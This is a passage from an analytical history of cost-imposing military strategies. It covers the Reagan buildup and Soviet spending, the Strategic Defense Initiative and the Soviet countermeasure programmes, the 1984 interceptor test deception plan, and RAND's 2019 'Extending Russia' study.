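The best argument that the American buildup raised Soviet military spending depends on delays. The Soviet government planned its economy five years at a time, and its plan for 1981 to 1985 was largely settled before Reagan had presented a budget. According to the April 1982 study, Soviet leaders also probably expected domestic resistance to hold American spending down, which gave them a reason to wait. A full response would then have appeared only in the plan for 1986 to 1990, when the CIA's later estimates show faster growth. Balzer's figure of an 8 percent rise in spending on territorial air defence in the mid-1980s fits this timing. American Heritage also quotes the Soviet general Makhmut Gareev, who said that the American buildup was intensifying "at a pace and in forms never noted before", which shows that the Soviet military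 had noticed the buildup but not that it got more money.

Delays can also support the opposite argument. New weapons usually take about a decade to develop, so many of those that entered Soviet service in 1986 had started as projects in the mid-1970s, when American spending was near its lowest. Buying them would have raised the Soviet budget in the late 1980s even if Carter had won a second term. The Soviet government could also have revised its five-year plans annually instead of waiting until 1986, and one would expect it to have done so if it had felt it had to match a 50 percent American increase over six years.

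If the estimates for 1981 were right, Soviet forces cost about $240 billion that year. Assuming this would have grown by 2 percent a year without Reagan's additions, it would have had to grow by about 5 percent a year for the Soviets to spend an extra $116 billion from 1982 to 1986, matching what Heritage thought Reagan had added to Carter's plans. That rate is at the top of the CIA's range for the decade before 1976 and more than twice its estimate for the years that followed. The CIA's estimates for the early 1980s don't suggest such a jump, so on this reckoning the exchange ratio was well below one.

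The American buildup may have influenced Soviet military spending even though that spending grew only modestly. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and without the buildup Moscow might have cut its military budget much earlier. When Gorbachev was already talking about "new thinking", the Defense Department reported that it had "yet to see any slackening of the growth of Soviet military power".

But the buildup would still have been a poor bargain if its only effect was to prevent a freeze. If the Soviets would otherwise have held spending at the 1981 level, growth of 2 percent a year would have cost them about $74 billion extra by 1986, for an exchange ratio of roughly 0.6. The ratio would reach one only if they had been planning cuts of a little over 1 percent a year. Such cuts would not be large for a government with a failing economy, but Reagan's advisers did not expect them. In April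 1982, before most of Reagan's money had been spent, they thought Soviet leaders would make sacrifices to keep their forces growing.

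## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet response

Most of Reagan's rearmament bought more and better versions of weapons both sides already had, but SDI was an attempt to change the nature of the competition. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research towards the "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The Soviet Union had spent two decades and a great deal of money on those missiles, and much of its standing as a superpower rested on them. People who believe the United States spent the Soviet Union into defeat often regard SDI as the final blow.

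Historians can now check the Soviet side of this story against documents. Vitalii Kataev, the official who blamed the Soviet missile buildup on competition within the defence industry, advised the Communist Party's secretary for that industry from 1974 to 1990. He kept copies of official papers and notes from the time. Podvig uses them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* to reconstruct what Moscow decided and when.

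### A defence in layers

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warheads, which coast through space before falling back into the atmosphere. SDI's planners wanted to attack at every stage of this flight. The first few minutes matter most, because a single hit then destroys every warhead on the missile, but reaching a missile so early generally requires weapons in orbit. Later, the defence has to tell real warheads from decoys. Researchers worked on interceptors that destroy a target by colliding with it, and on directed-energy weapons such as lasers and particle beams.

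Weinberger created an organization to run the programme in April 1984. Gerold Yonas, the organization's first chief scientist, recalls in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* that he helped prepare a five-year, $25 billion research plan. He says that all the beam weapons the planners considered had deficiencies and needed many scientific advances. The programme was at first limited to research, with a decision on whether to build anything planned for the early 1990s. In late 1986 Weinberger and his advisers drew up Phase I, a system of interceptors in orbit and on the ground, with beam weapons to follow. Reagan approved the outline that December.

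*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the programme's cost at $30.4 billion for fiscal years 1985 to 1993. Sensors took $7.9 billion, collision interceptors $7.4 billion and directed-energy weapons $5.2 billion, and most of the rest went on system studies and supporting technology. The average of $3.4 billion a year was a little over 1 percent of American military spending. On average, Congress provided 29 percent less than was requested.

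Building the system would have cost far more. The first estimate for Phase I, in June 1987, was $145.7 billion. By November 1989 it had fallen to $55.3 billion, because officials had redesigned parts of the system, reduced quantities and support costs, and changed their estimating models. The United States never deployed Phase I. Bush turned the programme towards defending against small or accidental attacks in January 1991, and in May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced "the end of the Star Wars era".

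### Three aims that pull apart

Reagan said he wanted SDI to protect people from missiles, and he seems to have meant it. In November 1985 he assured Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in a letter that the United States had "no intention of using its strategic defense program to gain any advantage" (quoted in Westwick 2008, *The strategic offense initiative?*). Others valued SDI as something to bargain with. The White House called it "a main inducement for the Soviets to negotiate for deep cuts". George Shultz, the Secretary of State, hoped to trade away capabilities that the United States did not yet have, and advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had got the overcoat.

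There is less evidence that anyone designed SDI to strain the Soviet economy. GAO reproduces a list of Phase I objectives that includes "Stress Soviet reaction cycle". This could refer to the Soviet weapons industry's ability to keep up, or to the time Soviet commanders would have to react in a war. The other objectives on the list are military, such as blunting a Soviet attack. Weinberger had already described technological competition as economic warfare, so he may well have hoped for an economic effect too.

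Robert McFarlane, who was Reagan's national security adviser when Weinberger set up the SDI organization, reportedly described SDI as "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas replied that "there was no sting, there was no plan". As chief scientist, he would not necessarily have known about a secret plan. But he always felt that SDI played some part in ending the Cold War, so he had no obvious reason to play down its cleverness.

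Each of these aims required a different Soviet reaction. Making missiles obsolete required Moscow to decide that buying more was pointless. Some supporters expected this, arguing that defences would devalue the large Soviet missiles and discourage further investment in them. Exhausting the Soviet Union required Moscow to keep buying missiles or to build its own missile defence. Using SDI as a bargaining chip required Moscow to agree to a treaty under which both sides spent less. As with antisubmarine warfare, supporters could therefore claim success almost whatever the Soviet Union did.

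### What an answer might have cost

*The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* (Lambeth and Lewis, 1988), a RAND report for the US Air Force, estimated what it would cost the Soviet Union to respond to a hypothetical American network of orbiting interceptors. It put the cost of keeping Soviet missiles effective against the network at about $12 billion over two decades, nearly as much as the Soviet Air Force would need to re-equip its fighter units with the MiG-29. Copying the American system could cost ten times as much or more.

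Whether the Soviet Union countered SDI or copied it would have decided which side came out ahead. If Phase I cost $55.3 billion, a $12 billion countermeasure programme gives an exchange ratio of about 0.2, while a $120 billion copy gives about 2.2. With the original Phase I estimate of $145.7 billion, the ratios fall to less than 0.1 and about 0.8. These figures are rough because RAND's hypothetical network was not Phase I and the conversion from roubles to dollars was uncertain. Under any reasonable adjustment, however, countermeasures would still have cost Moscow less than Phase I cost the United States.

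The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) worked in roubles and priced several possible responses:

| Response | What the Soviet Union would buy | Cost, billions of 1982 roubles |
|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm the defence | Ten years of increased production of intercontinental missiles | 73 |
| Go around it | 320 bombers, supporting tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 |
| Attack its satellites from the ground | A few hundred to 1,200 interceptors, with radars | Under 10 to 25 |
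| Attack its satellites from orbit | About 60 space mines, which destroy nearby satellites on command | 6 |
| Build a Soviet missile defence | 3,200 ground-based interceptors, with radars | 50 |

The CIA expected the Soviet Union to spend about half of the 73 billion on the same missiles anyway, and about two-fifths of the 33 billion on the same aircraft and cruise missiles. It was not predicting that Moscow would choose any of these options, or judging whether they would work.

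The CIA concluded that a limited Soviet response of new missiles, cruise missile carriers and anti-satellite weapons would have "only a modest impact" on Soviet defence spending or the economy. A comprehensive response that included a Soviet missile defence would require "unprecedented expenditures". Advanced defences would also use microelectronics and flexible manufacturing systems, which Gorbachev needed to modernize Soviet industry. Civilian industry would mostly have borne the loss, which suited a strategy of exhausting the Soviet economy better than one of diverting military resources from other weapons.

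### The scientists advise one thing and the ministries want another

SDI had little effect on Soviet planning at first. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons programmes, planned about twenty meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not connect the subject of any of them to Reagan's announcement. Soviet leaders condemned the speech, but neither the politicians nor the military yet realised how large the programme would be.

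The commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, to assess directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. Soviet researchers had good reason to be sceptical. Their own Terra-3 programme had worked on high-power lasers for missile defence until 1978, when the government ended it because the lasers were not good enough to stop warheads. According to the CIA, other early Soviet studies concluded that countering SDI would be quicker, easier and less risky than copying it.

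The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic. Internal reports had recommended continuing research on directed energy, which gave ministries and design bureaus an opening to ask for more. M. I. Gerasev of Moscow's Institute for the USA and Canada remembered "zealots" who "came running with comprehensive projects expecting to be showered with funds". Some of them got money. The CIA heard of a fivefold increase in funding for "space defense" research in 1984, and of one recipient whose funding for SDI-related work in 1985 was six times that of the year before.

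These multiples are large, but the sums they started from are unknown. The CIA also had information that overall funding for science and technology did not change in 1984, so the extra money for space research must have come from other research. If that is right, SDI diverted some research money within Soviet laboratories before it visibly affected the military budget.

Even at this stage, not every new Soviet space weapon was an answer to SDI. In November 1984, two weeks after the second test of an American anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft, the Soviet government approved a similar weapon called Kontakt. The American missile was not part of SDI, and industry justified Kontakt simply by saying that it needed what the Americans had.

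### The decision of July 1985

By the summer of 1985 the ministries had combined their proposals into one large package, which the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved on 15 July. Washington's debate at the time over whether to stop observing the limits in SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty, strengthened the case for a forceful answer.

The decision committed the Soviet Union to research and development, but not to deployment. Its goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case a multi-layered defence became necessary. Different ministries ran the two main programmes.

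D-20, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences. Its centrepiece was the A-135 system for protecting Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978 along with a successor, the A-235. Another project, the S-550, continued work begun in the early 1960s on short-range interceptors. D-20 also included Sambo, a scheme to protect missile silos by putting metal rods in the path of incoming warheads.

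SK-1000 looked more like SDI. It belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft, and included research on beam weapons and several ways of attacking satellites. The Skif orbiting laser and the Kaskad orbiting interceptor dated from the 1970s. The new projects were Kamin, for space mines, and Naryad-V, an interceptor to be launched on an existing ballistic missile.

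The ministry also put almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme into SK-1000, including the Energiya heavy rocket, the Buran shuttle and the Mir space station. Podvig thinks it probably did this to secure more reliable funding. Most of the expensive projects already existed and needed no additional commitment of resources, but an outsider looking at the whole package could easily have concluded that Reagan had provoked a Soviet effort on the scale of SDI.

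In December 1985, Soviet officials told reporters in Moscow that their country did not plan its own "Star Wars" research, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. But the government had approved the D-20 and SK-1000 programs five months earlier.

### The flight of Skif-DM

The Skif laser shows how quickly political support came and went. The programme began in 1976 but had produced no hardware by 1984, because nobody had a laser suitable for use in space. The ministry then ordered a demonstration spacecraft that would carry a laser designed for an aircraft and fly by the end of 1987. After the July 1985 decision, the government wanted a launch as early as 1986, even if the spacecraft was only a mock-up, which engineers called Skif-DM.

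Soviet engineers ended up building a spacecraft more elaborate than a mock-up, 37 metres long and weighing 80 tons. It carried targets to release and then track with a radar and a low-power laser, as well as equipment for testing the exhaust of a future weapon. But by the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade Reagan to keep SDI tests out of space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the tracking experiments and the exhaust test, and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, approved the launch only at the last moment.

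The Energiya rocket lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but Skif-DM failed to reach orbit and fell into the South Pacific. Podvig attributes the failure to a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system, while Westwick blames a faulty sensor that left it upside down when it fired its engines. By September all work on Skif-DM's successor had stopped, although nobody had formally cancelled it. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Moscow from a diplomatic embarrassment.

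### The cheap answer

Gorbachev and Reagan met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and failed to agree on arms cuts. On 14 October, two days after the meeting ended, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American missile defence. The military and the defence industry presented two programmes to the Defence Council in July 1987, and the government approved them soon afterwards.

The first, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), concentrated on getting missiles through the defence. Engineers could shorten the engines' burn time, leaving the defence less time to attack. They could coat a missile with heat-absorbing material and spin it so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also studied better decoys and warheads that could manoeuvre or glide. One design gave the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face several targets while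 the engines were still burning. Podvig reports a Soviet estimate that this would greatly improve the missile's chances without much loss of payload.

The second programme, Kontseptsiya-R, combined ground-based and air-launched weapons for attacking satellites. By Soviet estimates, it cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the saving, because SK-1000 included rockets and a space station that the Soviet Union would have paid for anyway. Kontseptsiya-R also contained older projects. Even so, the difference in cost is large enough to explain why the cheaper approach won. Kontseptsiya-R was an asymmetric response that relied mostly on technology Soviet industry already understood.

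The table shows where the main projects came from and what became of them, based on Podvig's account.

| Project | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A-135 defence of Moscow | Relabelled: approved in 1978 | Experimental service from December 1989 |
| Energiya rocket, Buran shuttle and Mir station | Relabelled: already under way | Energiya first flew in May 1987 |
| Skif orbiting laser | Relabelled and accelerated: begun in 1976 | Dropped by September 1987 |
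| Kaskad orbiting interceptor | Relabelled: begun in 1976 | Still active in 1990, probably dropped after 1991 |
| IS-MU ground-based anti-satellite weapon | Relabelled: upgrade under way by 1984 | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |
| Kontakt air-launched anti-satellite weapon | Relabelled: begun in 1984 to match a separate American weapon | Still active in 1990, probably dropped after 1991 |
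| Kamin space mines | New in 1985 | Still active in 1990, probably dropped after 1991 |
| Naryad-V anti-satellite weapon | New in 1985 | Test flight in November 1990 |
| Albatros missile with a gliding warhead | New in 1987 | Missile dropped in 1989, but glider flew in 1990 |
| Amulet anti-satellite interceptor for the Moscow system | New in 1987 | Still active in 1990, probably dropped after 1991 |

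Podvig found no evidence that the SK-1000 research on beam weapons continued after 1987. The Soviet Union did not put any of the Protivodeystviye measures into service. They were plans in case arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Designers could add the countermeasures to the new generation of Soviet missiles due in the mid-1990s.

Waiting also made sense because SDI might not last. The United States had opened a missile defence site in North Dakota in October 1975 and closed it four months later. Lambeth and Lewis thought that a well-informed Soviet observer could reasonably bet on SDI's "low staying power". In November 1987 the CIA had seen no major new weapons procurement in response to SDI, and it judged that Moscow expected to put off any major purchases until its 1991–95 plan. By the end of 1991 the United States had dropped the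 goal of stopping a massive Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Gorbachev and the race he didn't want

Before leaving for Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned that the Soviet Union could find itself in "an arms race that is beyond our strength". He said it would lose because the existing race had already pushed it to its limit. This is about the best evidence for the exhaustion argument, since it comes from the leader who would have had to pay for the race. But he also had to justify concessions to his colleagues, and a frightening forecast helped him do that. In March of the same year, he had asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" and told them to overcome their "obsession" with it.

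In his messages to Reagan, Gorbachev stressed a different danger. He wrote in June 1985 that Washington was really developing an offensive weapon that would let it strike first, almost instantly. Westwick argues that this fear was real, not just propaganda. A laser that can burn through a rising missile might also hit targets on the ground, and an American intelligence assessment of September 1983 had noted that space weapons could be used this way. American physicists told the State Department in 1986 that such attacks were feasible but much less effective than nuclear weapons. Gorbachev was still raising the danger at the Moscow summit in May 1988.

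Lambeth and Lewis thought Moscow opposed SDI partly to protect its prestige, since SDI threatened to make the most impressive Soviet weapons worthless. Soviet opposition therefore does not show by itself that Moscow feared the expense.

By the Washington summit of December 1987, Gorbachev was telling Reagan to go ahead and deploy SDI if he wanted to. "I think you're wasting money," he said. "I don't think it will work." He would have had reason to say this whether or not he was still worried, because years of loud Soviet objections had made SDI a more valuable bargaining chip.

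Gorbachev also had to worry about his own defence industry. Podvig writes that Soviet political leaders were not confident they could control its programmes, and saw a real prospect that it would deploy some of them. Limits on SDI would have taken away the industry's best argument for these programmes. When Gorbachev spoke of a race beyond Soviet strength, he was probably thinking partly of what his own ministries would demand.

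### Did SDI force Moscow to settle?

Those who consider SDI decisive argue that it moved the competition into computing, sensors and other fields in which the United States had a large lead, when the Soviet economy was already under strain. In their account, Soviet leaders saw that their system could not keep up, so they made concessions and eventually gave up the contest. The Yale historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Genrikh Trofimenko, a Russian specialist in international politics, claimed that 99 percent of Russians believed that Reagan's insistence on SDI had won the Cold War.

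On this view, SDI should have changed Soviet behaviour in arms control talks. Lambeth and Lewis considered it pivotal in bringing Moscow back to negotiations, which the Soviet delegation had left in November 1983. Podvig disagrees. The two countries agreed in November 1984 to resume talks, but in the documents he studied, the Soviet military and defence industry did not specifically consider SDI in their estimates until about 1985. Soviet positions on the main issues also stayed much as they had been in 1983, although a government desperate to stop SDI would presumably have offered concessions.

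The Reykjavik summit provides evidence for both sides. Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, which supporters of SDI can take as proof that it put pressure on Moscow. He withdrew them when Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. The programme may therefore have encouraged the offer, but it also prevented an agreement. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles followed in 1987, after Moscow stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI.

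Podvig concludes that SDI was an obstacle to disarmament. It encouraged people in Moscow who benefited from confrontation, and Soviet negotiators preferred to postpone cuts rather than trade missiles for limits on SDI. It also failed to discourage investment in missiles, since the Soviet Union started several projects to help its missiles get through. In his view, confidence that cheap countermeasures would work allowed Soviet leaders to drop the issue.

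The dates make that last step less certain. Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missile talks from SDI early in 1987, several months before the government approved the countermeasure programmes. Studies had begun the previous October, and their early results may have reassured him, but the formal decision came too late to explain the change. Westwick adds that Moscow kept linking SDI to the separate talks on long-range missiles until 1989, which is hard to explain if countermeasures had resolved its concerns in 1987.

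Soviet scientists who advised Gorbachev dismissed the claim that SDI brought down the Soviet Union. Velikhov called it "a kind of a historic injustice", and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Soviet space research institute, called it "nonsense". They had argued at the time that SDI would not work, so they were also defending their own advice.

Lazzari, an American naval officer, argues in his thesis *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (2008) that Gorbachev would most likely have tried to end the Cold War even without SDI, because of the economic crisis, domestic politics and other Western actions. In his view, SDI gave Gorbachev one more strong reason to negotiate. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme, though it leaves open how much difference SDI made.

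The claim that SDI exhausted the Soviet economy is much weaker than the claim that it encouraged negotiation. Podvig thinks it unlikely that the Soviet response caused any measurable economic stress, because few projects were new and most never went beyond paper research. He admits that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, and he judges the scale of the programmes mainly by flight tests and deployed hardware. That method could miss expensive laboratory work. But the CIA also expected the research phase to need few resources compared with weapons procurement, which the Soviet Union had not reached.

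If fear of future costs did push Gorbachev towards a settlement, SDI worked by making the competition look too expensive to continue. SDI would then have reduced Soviet military spending, and the Soviet leadership would have avoided exhaustion by recognizing the danger in time.

### The 1984 interceptor test and the deception plan

A state might try to impose costs without building an expensive weapon, if it can convince its rival that the weapon exists. In August 1993 the New York Times reported that the Reagan administration had done this with missile defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former officials said the Pentagon had rigged a 1984 test and fed Moscow "half-truths and lies". They claimed the deception had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars. Weinberger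 would neither confirm nor deny that he had approved it.

The test was part of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an Army project that began in 1977, well before SDI. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an Army account, describes how it worked. A missile launched from California carried a mock warhead towards the central Pacific, and an interceptor took off from Kwajalein Atoll about twenty minutes later. The interceptor found its target with an infrared sensor and unfolded a set of metal spokes 13 feet across to increase its chance of a collision. The first three attempts failed. The fourth, on 10 June 1984, hit the target at a combined speed of more than four miles per second.

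GAO investigated the allegations and found that the deception plan was real but had not produced the 1984 hit. According to a summary of GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the plan was to make near misses look like hits in the first two tests to influence Soviet perceptions and arms control talks. It did not affect the outcome of either test, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not interfere with the interceptor.

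GAO concluded that the interceptor did hit its target in the fourth test and that the collision, rather than an explosive charge, destroyed the target. The interceptor's onboard sensor guided it without help from a homing beacon. The Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect. GAO considered this reasonable given the doubts about how well the sensor would perform, but the Defense Department did not tell Congress about the change or the deception plan. The Eagle reports GAO's finding that the test was genuine but omits the deception plan.

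Faking a test could, in theory, have been an effective way to impose costs. The deception equipment would have been cheap compared with a missile defence, so even a small Soviet reaction could have cost Moscow far more than the deception cost the United States. But the plan's stated purpose was to affect negotiations, and there is no sign that the planners had worked out how Moscow would spend money in response. The Soviet documents also do not support the claim that the deception led Moscow to spend tens of billions. Most of the large projects that Moscow later labelled as answers to SDI had started before the first of these tests.

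False beliefs about SDI did reach Gorbachev, though not necessarily from the Army. Advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defences, and that American planners thought a layered system should let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. Yonas suggests that the CIA may have contributed through Project Farewell, which supplied the Soviet Union with false technical information, but he can't show that it did. Soviet weapons makers also had reasons to exaggerate American progress, as did Reagan's officials when they asked Congress for money.

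These exaggerations do not seem to have made Gorbachev spend more. According to Shultz, who discussed Reykjavik with Yonas in 2014, Gorbachev was convinced that the Americans already had a technology that could become extremely effective against his missiles. He therefore insisted on keeping SDI in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Yonas, who knew how little the programme had achieved by then, believes the two men came close to abolishing nuclear weapons.

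## RAND's 2019 study of ways to overextend Russia

*Extending Russia* (Dobbins, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), a RAND study sponsored by the US Army, took Marshall's idea of steering a competition towards American strengths and applied it to Vladimir Putin's government. Because RAND published its plan for straining Russia, the plan is much easier to examine than the intentions of Reagan's officials, which historians have to piece together from directives, leaks and memoirs.

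*Extending Russia* defines "extending" as leading Russia, without using violence, to overextend its armed forces or its economy, or to lose prestige at home or abroad. It considers only measures whose main purpose would be to strain Russia. Protecting NATO allies might also cost Moscow money, but the report's definition of a cost-imposing strategy excludes it. The report also rates options that RAND's researchers thought were bad.

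### Ratings instead of prices

Dobbins and colleagues first analyzed Russian weaknesses and fears, since a measure can provoke spending only if Russian leaders know about it and already worry about something like it. With help from a panel of experts, they then drew up economic, geopolitical, ideological and military options. They rated each low, medium or high for its likelihood of extending Russia, its benefits, and its costs and risks.

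These ratings are judgments on a coarse scale. The researchers lacked the space and resources to estimate what any option would cost either side, so the study can't give an exchange ratio for any of them. RAND's twelve-page summary, *Overextending and Unbalancing Russia*, lists 47 options, 33 of them military. Three of its ratings differ from those in the full report.

The table gives the full report's ratings for the main military options, with three others for comparison.

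| Option | Likelihood of extending Russia | Benefits | Costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base bombers within range of Russia | High | Medium | Low |
| Base fighters close to Russia | Low | Medium | High |
| Put more tactical nuclear weapons in Europe | High | Low | High |
| Develop longer-range cruise missiles | High | High | Medium |
| Develop longer-range anti-radar missiles | High | High | Medium |
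| Develop unmanned strike aircraft | High | Medium | Medium |
| Develop more stealth aircraft | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Improve electronic warfare | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Build non-nuclear missiles with global range | Medium | Medium | High |
| Reposition missile defences | Low | Low | Medium |
| Develop space-based weapons | Low | Medium | High |
| Break out of nuclear arms control | Low | Medium | High |
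| Increase naval presence near Russia | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Increase naval research | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Build more ballistic missile submarines | Low | Low | Low |
| Counter Russia's Black Sea buildup | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Send more US ground forces to Europe | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Strengthen European ground forces | Low | High | Low |
| Put large NATO forces on Russia's borders | Medium | Medium | High |
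| Hold exercises that practise a counterattack | High | Medium | High |
| Deploy new intermediate-range missiles in Europe | High | Medium | High |
| Develop drone swarms to defeat Russian defences | High | High | High |
| *Expand US energy production* | High | High | Low |
| *Impose deeper sanctions* | High | High | High |
| *Give Ukraine lethal aid* | Medium | High | High |

### Bombers and missiles

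The study rated bombers highly because the United States already owned them. It could send them periodically to Britain, the west coast of continental Europe or Guam, close enough to threaten Russian targets but beyond the reach of most Russian missiles. Many would be in the air during a crisis, so Russia could not count on destroying them at their bases. Russia would have to improve its air defences and harden its command centres or make them mobile.

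Fighters have shorter ranges than bombers and would need bases much closer to Russia. Moscow could plan to hit those airfields at little cost, since it already had most of the missiles it would need. Each side would also have very little warning of an attack by the other.

The study is less consistent about tactical nuclear weapons. In the main text, Dobbins and colleagues call bombers combined with extra nuclear weapons in Europe the most promising change in deployment. Yet they rate the nuclear weapons low on benefits and high on risks, partly because Russia might build more missiles to hit the bases instead of spending on air defence. The summary lists the bombers among the most promising options but leaves out the nuclear weapons.

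RAND gave its best military ratings to new cruise missiles and anti-radar missiles that aircraft could launch from outside the range of Russian defences. To stop the aircraft before they fired, Russia would need longer-range radars and interceptor missiles, and perhaps a new long-range fighter able to face the most advanced American ones. Unmanned aircraft could overwhelm air defences if they were cheap enough to build in large numbers. Stealth bombers would worry Moscow too, but they cost more, and the United States would have had to give up other launchers to add nuclear-capable bombers under the arms control limits of the time.

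The problem with electronic warfare was secrecy. Jamming equipment works best when the enemy doesn't know what it can do, but Russia would not pay to counter an improvement it hadn't heard of. Schelling had raised the same objection to secrecy.

All these ratings assume that Russia fears American air power enough to keep paying for protection. Dobbins and colleagues support this with Russian military writing and doctrine. They also claim that American air and space programmes "goaded" Moscow into spending billions of roubles during the Cold War. The evidence on Soviet air defences and SDI is more doubtful than this claim implies, though Dobbins and colleagues acknowledge that historians disagree about SDI.

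### Missile defence, space weapons and nuclear arms

Missile defence did badly for much the same reason that countering SDI looked cheaper than copying it. Russia could overwhelm the existing American systems, and any planned upgrades, with a small part of its current missile force. Adding missiles would also cost Russia less than adding interceptors would cost the United States. If the United States turned its defences towards Russia, they would protect less well against missiles from the Middle East and North Korea.

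Weapons in orbit would be expensive and follow predictable paths, so Russia could attack them from the ground with much cheaper weapons. Dobbins and colleagues warn that an arms race in missile defences or space weapons would mean "falling prey to a cost-imposing strategy against the United States".

Non-nuclear missiles able to strike anywhere on Earth within about an hour might lead Russia to harden its bases or build missile defences. But some versions would fly like nuclear missiles, so Russia might not be able to tell them apart until they exploded, and it could fire its own nuclear weapons before then.

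The low likelihood rating for breaking out of nuclear arms control is puzzling, because the researchers thought Moscow would "almost certainly follow suit, whatever the cost". They seem to have rated the option low because an arms race would probably cost the United States at least as much as Russia. For tactical nuclear weapons, a high likelihood seems to mean only that Russia would react. A planner who sorted the options by likelihood would therefore be comparing ratings of different things.

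### Ships and submarines

At the end of the Cold War, the Soviet navy had more than 200 major surface warships. By 2015 the Russian navy had 31 and mostly operated near Russia's coasts. Dobbins and colleagues thought it very unlikely that Russia would pay to rebuild an ocean-going fleet, so sending more American surface ships might provoke little response.

Submarines offered better prospects because hunting them is slow and expensive. The United States and its allies could operate submarines near Russia's Arctic bases and occasionally let Russia detect them. Russia might then spend heavily on finding them without becoming much better at it. New submarine-launched weapons for attacking air defences or armoured vehicles could add to the pressure, though Russia might accept the extra damage in a war.

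The "low" rating for the costs and risks of a larger naval presence is hard to accept. According to the same chapter, threatening Russia's ballistic missile submarines could make it more inclined to strike first, and demand for American attack submarines already exceeded supply. By contrast, building more American ballistic missile submarines would probably not provoke a Russian response, because searching two oceans for them would be far too expensive.

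The researchers preferred putting anti-ship missiles on NATO territory by the Black Sea, most likely in Romania, to sending more American ships there. The missiles would make Russia's bases in Crimea more expensive to defend. The ships would be within range of Russian missiles, and a treaty limits how long they can stay.

### Ground forces

The researchers drew some evidence from NATO's 2016 decision to send a battalion each to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Russia announced two new armies and three new divisions in reply, but most of the troops were to come from existing units, and Russia appeared to be placing them around Ukraine instead of near the Baltic states. Its defence budget fell slightly in 2017. Dobbins and colleagues concluded that the battalions had not affected Russia's overall military investment.

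Larger forces would cost more and might not change this. Adding three American brigades in Europe would cost roughly $1 billion a year even if the Army drew them from existing units, and Russia could respond more cheaply because it would be operating at home. Stronger European armies would help deter an attack, but if they stayed in western Europe they would give Russia little reason to spend more. Large forces on the border would be more likely to provoke a costly reaction, but Russia might overwhelm them before help arrived. An exercise in retaking lost NATO territory could look like preparation for invading Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

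The treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles was still in force while RAND did this work, though Washington accused Moscow of breaking it. Deploying such missiles in Europe would almost certainly make Russia spend money, but it would also revive the fear of an attack that left leaders only minutes to decide. A milder option was to fund a missile without deploying it, to push Russia back into compliance. RAND acknowledged in a footnote that this could "succeed" in extending Russia only if it first failed to restore compliance. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

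Drone swarms and weapons such as powerful lasers had the highest ratings for both benefits and risks. They were the most likely to make Russia spend because they could undermine the defences that protect its command centres and nuclear forces, a threat Moscow could not ignore. Dobbins and colleagues thought Russian leaders might even consider preventive war to stop their deployment.

### Oil before arms

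Expanding American energy production was the only option rated high for both likelihood of success and benefits, and low for costs and risks. More supply would lower world prices and cut the income Russia used to pay for its government and armed forces. The United States could do this without its allies and would probably benefit economically. Sanctions could hurt Russia faster, but they carried substantial costs and needed at least the European Union to take part.

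These measures work differently from an arms race. Weapons that threaten Russia give it a reason to spend more on its military, while cheap oil leaves it with less money to spend. Together they could strain its budget, but cheap oil alone would count as a success if Russian military spending fell.

Dobbins and colleagues told the Army that extending Russia should not fall primarily to it, or even to the armed forces as a whole. The Army paid for the study, which makes this advice more credible. Pezard (2022), in *U.S. Strategic Competition with Russia*, reviewed 58 RAND reports and found military and informational topics overrepresented, partly because of sponsors' requirements. Most of the options in the 2019 study were also military, but Dobbins and colleagues rated the energy option above all of them.

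### Who would pay if it went wrong

Dobbins and colleagues warned that most of the measures were escalatory and that Russia would probably escalate in turn. Both countries would have to take resources from other uses, even if the United States could bear this more easily. China might also respond to measures aimed at Russia in ways that strained the United States. They concluded that in most cases straining Russia was not a good enough reason by itself to adopt a measure.

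American partners could suffer the most. Russia was already fighting in eastern Ukraine through forces it supported, and more American weapons could increase its losses and spending there. But Russia might respond with a new offensive and take more territory. Its losses and spending would rise further, but the United States would still suffer a setback and Ukraine would lose lives and land. An exchange ratio that compared only American and Russian spending would leave out Ukraine's losses.

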